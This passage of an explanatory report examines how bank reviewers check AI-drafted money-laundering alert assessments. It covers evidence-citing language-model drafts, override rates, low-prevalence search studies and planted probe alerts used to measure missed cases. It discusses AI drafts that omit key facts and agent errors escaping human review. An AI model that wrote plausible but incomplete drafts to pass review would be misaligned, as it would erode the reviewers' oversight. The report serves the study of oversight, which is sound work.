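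They did estimate how many mules the model missed. In a test on past cases, about one in five known mules scored too low to produce an alert. The test included only cases that someone had already reviewed, so it does not show how many mules went unnoticed among the tens of thousands of others. It also did not measure how many mules the analysts missed.

The analysts said the explanations reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. They also said the text let them judge quickly whether a prediction was plausible before committing to a full investigation. This helps when the explanation is right, but it also means the text influences how far they look. If analysts used a no-concern draft in the same way, they could skip the full investigation because the draft seemed plausible.

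Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on only 20 cases, all confirmed mules. Independent evaluators gave the language model that OCBC chose an average of 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness, meaning coverage of the important signals in the case. A rival model scored higher for completeness, at 3.3, but lower for accuracy. Because every case was a mule, the test could not show how often a model would give an innocent explanation for suspicious activity. The scores suggest that a draft can be mostly accurate and still leave out facts an analyst would want.

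### Drafts that must cite their evidence

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tried to make a language model's drafts easier to trust by requiring evidence for what it writes. Their system retrieves the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the transactions and similar past cases. The model must cite this evidence and separately list any evidence that contradicts its conclusion or is missing. A checking program rejects citations to evidence that does not exist, as well as wrong amounts and dates.

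The system then uses what Torres and colleagues call counterfactual checks to test whether the reasons it gives are the ones that matter. It removes a key piece of evidence or changes a fact, such as the presence of a structuring pattern, and runs the model again. If the model still gives the same reason without the supporting evidence, it was not relying on the evidence it cited.

The system was evaluated mainly on synthetic alerts modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord, where labels showed which alerts were suspicious.

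| | Suspicious alerts escalated | Escalations that were correct | Citations to real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules or thresholds | 78% | 18% | Not applicable |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% | 62% |
| With retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% | 96% |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 75% | 53% | 98% |

The full system made far fewer needless escalations than simple rules and caught almost as many suspicious alerts, but it still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. Some of that quarter may have received the middle recommendation, "monitor", instead of "dismiss". Almost all the system's citations were valid, so a reviewer who clicked on every link would confirm that the evidence existed but might not learn that the recommendation was wrong.

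Whether a 75 percent detection rate would help a bank depends on its reviewers. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer found 70 percent of suspicious alerts working alone, and an agent that flagged 75 percent would raise that to only 72.5 percent. Torres and colleagues compared their system's recommendations with the labels, but not with the decisions of people who had read the recommendations, so their results do not provide the real figures for this calculation.

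The counterfactual checks could be more useful to a reviewer than the citations. For 58 percent of alerts, the system found a small, plausible change that would alter the recommendation. The draft on the restaurant could then include a note that the recommendation would be to escalate if the deposits were well above normal takings. The reviewer would know to check this, even if the system had missed it.

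### What a bank could measure from its own log

The accounts of the FIS, Starling and McKinsey systems include no figures for missed suspicious alerts, how often people overrule an agent, or how long they spend on no-concern drafts. However, FIS's agent logs each recommendation and the analyst's final decision, so a bank could calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that analysts reject.

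Two reviewers can have the same override rate but catch very different numbers of suspicious alerts. Suppose each receives the 860 no-concern drafts, five of them wrong, and overrides ten, a rate of about 1.2 percent. One catches four of the five suspicious alerts and the other catches none. Investigators would later find that the first reviewer had been right four times, but they would not see the suspicious alert that reviewer closed or the five that the other closed. A bank that set a target for overrides could make matters worse, because reviewers can meet it by escalating innocent alerts.

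Review times are also hard to interpret alone. A short review may mean that the agent has done its job, or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Review times are more informative when the bank also knows which records the reviewer opened. If a reviewer closes an alert in 20 seconds without opening any records, the decision rests entirely on the agent's draft. Comparing reviewers' habits in their first week with the agent and six months later would show whether they check less as they get used to it. Checking less would be reasonable if the agent had proved accurate.

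To count the cases its reviewers miss, a bank needs another source of answers. OCBC can use the orders that Singapore's police issue to seize suspected criminal money. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on these orders and on cases that analysts had confirmed. A bank could also check which customers named in such orders had earlier alerts, and count how many of those alerts its reviewers had closed. If the bank had introduced an AI agent during the period covered, it could compare the results from before and after.

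This would measure misses only among the criminals the police found, who may be the less careful ones, and the orders can arrive long after the alert. The sample would also be small. If 40 such customers each had an earlier alert and reviewers had closed ten of those alerts, the estimated miss rate would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 40 percent. A bank would need several times as many cases to tell whether its agent had made reviewers somewhat better or worse.

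## Trials of ways to reduce missed rare cases

A bank that relies on police orders to discover the cases it missed learns of only a few, and late. It could instead plant its own suspicious alerts among the real ones and measure how often reviewers miss them. Experiments suggest that these probes may also help people find more of the real targets.

### Known targets among the real ones

Becker and colleagues tested probes on students in four experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on screens of 12 letters. One block had 250 trials without feedback, and a tenth of them contained a T. For half of the students, another block had the same mix plus 50 probes scattered among the real trials. Every probe contained a T, and a red circle appeared around it after the student answered. With the probes included, a quarter of the trials in that block contained a T.

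The students found more of the real Ts in the block with probes, and false alarms stayed very rare. The other students got their 50 extra trials together in the middle of the block, with a T in half of them, and improved about as much. Both groups took longer to answer "no" when they had extra trials (2.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.76 without them).

The second experiment had two targets, a T and an O, and varied how many probes contained each. When every probe contained the same letter, students found that letter more often but not the other. When a letter appeared in a fifth of the probes, students found it slightly more often, and the improvement grew with the share of probes containing it.

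Eye-tracking in the third experiment helped explain this. Probes raised detection from 68 to 76 percent, but students looked at about as many letters before answering "no" as they did without probes, roughly 17 of the 24 on the screen. However, they now looked first at letters resembling the target in most of the probes. Misses in which the eyes never landed on the target fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent of targets, which accounted for about 70 percent of the total improvement. The probes therefore worked mainly by guiding where students looked. A higher quitting threshold may also have helped in the other three experiments, where students with probes were slower to answer "no".

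In the fourth experiment, about half of the 81 students received no feedback on the probes, so they could not tell probes from real trials. These students still found more of the letter that most probes contained. Becker's team concluded that probes help mainly by making targets seem more common. The team still recommends feedback, partly because the students who received it were more accurate overall. This accuracy gap is weak support for feedback, because it was not reliably larger with probes than in the block without them, where nobody received feedback.

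Feedback on every decision can have the opposite effect. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, found no evidence that feedback helped. Feedback given only on probes differs because it always concerns a target.

### More detections and more false alarms

False alarms were so rare in Becker's experiments that the researchers could not calculate d′ or the criterion. A slightly greater readiness to say "yes" might have looked like a pure improvement. In harder searches, it can also lead to more false alarms.

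*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe's team tested blocks of frequent targets. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2 percent of the images contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 images interrupted this search. Half the images in those blocks contained a target, and people received feedback. They then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same. Later studies of newly trained airport screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer found that d′ improved as well.

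The effect of such a block wears off within a few dozen trials. That takes minutes in a laboratory, but a few dozen alerts could take a reviewer several days. It is unclear whether the effect fades with the number of decisions or with time.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets would be a better use of people's time than a second reader. In the Australian screening service they studied, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settled disagreements. In the experiment, one person viewed each image and used the time saved by skipping the second reading to view extra images that always contained a target. This raised target prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. The researchers told participants about the extra images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

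The planted targets probably raised detection of a T on a noisy background, and there was weaker evidence that they raised d′. They probably also raised detection of a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the size of the gain in detection is uncertain.

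Suspicious alerts resemble the fuzzy disc more than the T, since many innocent accounts look much like them. A bank should therefore expect probes to produce more needless escalations. It might accept these more readily than a screening clinic would accept false alarms, because they take up investigators' time but don't put healthy women through further tests.

### Threat images at airports

Many airports already use probes, in the form of software that inserts stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines this software. Screeners learn at once when they have found one of the pictures. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

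Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88 percent of the projected threats, but they would probably find a smaller share of real ones. When 51 screeners examined a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third unrealistic, a figure adjusted for the extra missed images in the sample. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some were in places where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 percent of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was inside a bag.

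The scores are better for comparing screeners than for measuring absolute performance. Screeners who find more projected threats also do better in a certification test, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. That rate comes from a different test and is not directly comparable with the scores, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a high score on projected threats as proof that screeners are catching real ones.

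There is some evidence that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rates rose at airports that adopted it compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But performance data on the system are classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell which settings work or how large the benefit is.

### Planting suspicious alerts

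Suppose a bank has a queue of 1,000 alerts, 50 of them suspicious, and wants its reviewers to see a prevalence of 10 percent instead of 5. If it adds n suspicious probes, the apparent prevalence is (50 + n)/(1,000 + n), which reaches 0.10 when n is about 56. If real cases were rarer, with only 10 suspicious alerts in the 1,000, the bank would need 100 probes. GAO's community bank, with nine SARs from 7,000 alerts, would need 768, or about 85 for every alert that led to a SAR.

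Reviewing 56 probes at 30 minutes each would take 28 hours, compared with 500 hours for the real alerts. Building the probes could take longer: if an experienced investigator needed four hours for each, the set would take 224 hours, or about 11 hours per queue if the bank used the same set for 20 reviewers. Those reviewers would then have to avoid discussing the cases with each other.

The criterion formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats both errors as equally bad, raising apparent prevalence from 5 to 10 percent changes the results for the real alerts as follows.

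| | No probes | 56 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 16 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Innocent alerts escalated | 6 of 950 | 17 of 950 |

Investigating the 11 additional needless escalations would take about eight hours, using FinCEN's figure of 45 minutes each. Including the time to build and review the probes, the bank would spend about 47 hours to find seven more suspicious alerts, or just under seven hours per alert.

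That estimate is optimistic because people usually adjust their criterion less than the formula recommends, and reviewers who learn which alerts were probes could work out that real cases are as rare as ever. Chen and Howe's participants knew about the planted targets and still said "yes" more often, so this knowledge may not cancel the effect. But probes were also much more frequent in the laboratory. Becker's students saw one probe for every five real trials in the first experiment and one for every three in the others. At those rates, this queue would need 200 to 333 probes, which would take 100 to 167 hours to review.

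A bank could make probes credible by changing the names, dates and amounts in old cases, much as Evans and colleagues disguised old mammograms. It would need to supply the whole file, including the account history, identity documents and details of the other parties to the payments. Riz à Porta's team note that airports can prepare and check complete images in advance, but only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. Alert reviewers seldom meet the customer, so preparing complete cases is easier for a bank. A reviewer might still discover a probe by looking for an invented restaurant in a company register or telephoning the branch.

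The bank could check whether its probes are realistic by mixing them with real alerts and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the fakes. It should include difficult cases, because a set of obvious ones would make reviewers look better than they are. It would also have to keep the invented customers separate from real accounts and stop an escalated probe before anyone files a SAR on it.

Probes would also let the bank estimate the miss rate, which it cannot do from ordinary records. If reviewers closed 17 of the 56 probes, the estimate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20 to 43 percent. This estimate would apply to the bank's invented cases, and real launderers may be harder to catch.

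The largest limitation is that the benefit depends on what the probes contain. If all 56 involve structuring, reviewers may learn to open the cash records first and do no better at catching trade-based laundering. A bank can add probes for trade-based laundering, but not for methods it doesn't know about.

Evidence on related methods is slightly more encouraging. In the 2007 experiments, seeing one tool frequently helped people find a rarer tool, but seeing a water bottle frequently did not help them find a rare gun. Becker's team suggest that varied probes might help people find other members of a broad category, such as weapons, but this needs testing. Money laundering may be too varied a category for this to work, since six cash deposits and an overpriced shipment of machine parts look very different on screen.

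### Remedies that failed or had a price

Several ways of making people search more thoroughly have failed, including the 2007 "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split the display into parts, which did not help. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which an eye-tracker showed people, as they searched, which areas they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly, and the effect of rarity was unchanged. Showing a bank's reviewers a list of unopened records might also fail, although they can act on such a list more easily than on eye-tracker feedback.

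*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* tested whether being filmed would stop people from becoming stricter. Becker's team report that filming improved detection overall but did not reduce the gap between rare and frequent targets. A psychologist studying rarity would count that as a failure, but a bank would still welcome fewer misses.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports five experiments on motivation, in which 4 percent of images contained a target. Each group had 20 untrained volunteers. In the first experiment, some volunteers read after each block that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers, compared with 20 percent for most people, regardless of how they had actually done. The table compares the volunteers in each experiment with a group that did not receive the treatment.

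| Treatment | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of many misses | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
| False report of many misses and many false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | More |
| Signed pledge to do one's best | Letters | Fewer | No reliable change |
| Signed pledge to do one's best | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Text stressing the medical importance of the task | Mammograms | Fewer | No reliable change |

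Falsely telling volunteers that they had missed many targets changed their criterion but not d′, so they missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. Volunteers who were told that they were doing better than average performed no differently from those who were told nothing. A bank that lied to its reviewers about their results would soon lose their trust, but it could use probes to give them true figures.

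Stressing the importance of the task worked best with mammograms, and it would be cheap to try with alert reviewers. But each volunteer saw only 20 cancers in a single session, and the effect may fade for someone who has reviewed alerts for two years and often heard that the work matters. Money may work for longer. In an experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues, rewarding correct answers and penalizing misses narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common targets.

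The evidence on having two people search the same items is mixed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* counts a 2007 experiment as a success, whereas Becker's team and Chen and Howe count it as a failure. Chen and Howe explain that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. A later experiment by Kunar and colleagues found that having two searchers reduced the effect of rarity.

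In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) distinguish misses caused by bad luck from those caused by something about the image or the target. A second look can catch a target missed through bad luck, but a target that is hard to find will probably be missed again.

In an invented example, a reviewer misses 15 of 50 suspicious alerts. If all the misses are bad luck, a second reviewer with the same ability would miss about 30 percent of those 15, leaving between four and five. If ten of the 15 are cases that nobody recognises and only five are bad luck, the second reviewer would leave about 11. Reading the whole queue again at 30 minutes per alert would take 500 hours, or about 48 hours per additional case found if all the misses were bad luck and about 114 hours if only five were. In the mammography experiment, at least one laboratory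 reader found each cancer the clinic had missed, which supports the bad-luck explanation.

### Choosing the most suspicious item

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that changing one instruction almost eliminated the effect of rarity in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Instead of asking whether a target was present, Taylor and colleagues had people pick, on every trial, the item that looked most like the target, even if there was no target. When a target was present, people often picked it.

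A likely reason is that people could not answer "nothing here", so they could not give that answer too soon or too readily. The drawback is that they also picked something on every trial without a target. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to fix this by adding a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the effect of rarity returned in this second answer. The first step can direct attention to the right item, but people must still decide how much evidence they need to say yes, and they can demand more when targets are rare.

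A bank could ask reviewers to name the most suspicious fact in each file before deciding what to do. For the restaurant, they would probably name the six cash deposits, but they could still decide that it had a good month. The instruction might therefore reduce misses caused by overlooked evidence, but not those caused by evidence judged harmless.

The bank could avoid the yes-or-no decision by having reviewers compare alerts in batches of ten and escalate the most suspicious one in each. If 50 suspicious alerts were spread at random over 100 batches, about 40 batches would contain at least one. Reviewers who always chose correctly would escalate about 40 suspicious alerts and 60 harmless ones. Real reviewers would sometimes choose wrongly, and the bank would have to explain why it closed a suspicious alert that shared a batch with a more suspicious one.

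### Reviewing no-concern drafts

Some of these ideas could help reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical queue, the agent wrote 860 no-concern drafts, and five were wrong. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each draft and catches 20 percent of the wrong ones, the review takes 43 hours and finds one of the five.

The bank could plant probes, which are suspicious alerts with a wrong draft attached. Adding 40 would raise the apparent share of wrong drafts from 0.6 to 5 percent and add two hours of review. The best probes would have drafts that contain only true statements but leave out the fact that matters. In the fourth experiment, Becker's probes raised detection of the most frequently probed target by about eight percentage points. The same gain here would mean finding, on average, 1.4 of the five cases instead of one. Probes might be more useful for measuring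 how closely reviewers check, but too many could lead reviewers to distrust good drafts.

Another option is to let the agent gather the evidence but hide its verdict until the reviewer has decided. If this worked as well as the careful reading considered earlier and added ten minutes per alert, the reviewer would find 3.5 of the five cases in 186 hours. That would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. The mammogram experiments also give this option limited support, because delaying the machine's advice did not help people find cancers on images with no box.

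A bank that could not spare the time could have reviewers examine fewer drafts more thoroughly. At 13 minutes each, 43 hours would cover about 200 of the 860 drafts. In a random sample of that size, reviewers would find an average of about 0.8 cases, slightly fewer than by skimming every draft. If the bank could choose the 200 riskiest drafts, and these included three of the five wrong ones, reviewers would find about two.

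| Approach | Review time | Wrong drafts caught, of five | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim every draft | 43 hours | 1 | Doctors checking drafted replies to patients |
| Skim every draft, with 40 probes | 45 hours | 1.4 | Letter searches without machine advice |
| Decide before seeing the verdict | 186 hours | 3.5 | Volunteers searching mammograms |
| Examine 200 random drafts in depth | 43 hours | 0.8 | None of the experiments described here |
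| Examine the 200 riskiest drafts in depth | 43 hours | 2.1 | Swedish breast screening, with a second reader only for high-risk images |

The detection rates are assumptions, and the tests in the last column did not involve alerts. Choosing the riskiest drafts also requires a risk score that uses information the agent overlooked. If the score comes from the same agent, the agent's most confident mistakes will be among the 660 drafts nobody examines. Spending part of the 43 hours on a random sample would give the bank a chance to find these mistakes, but with only five wrong drafts in 860, it would need many months of samples to estimate how common they are.
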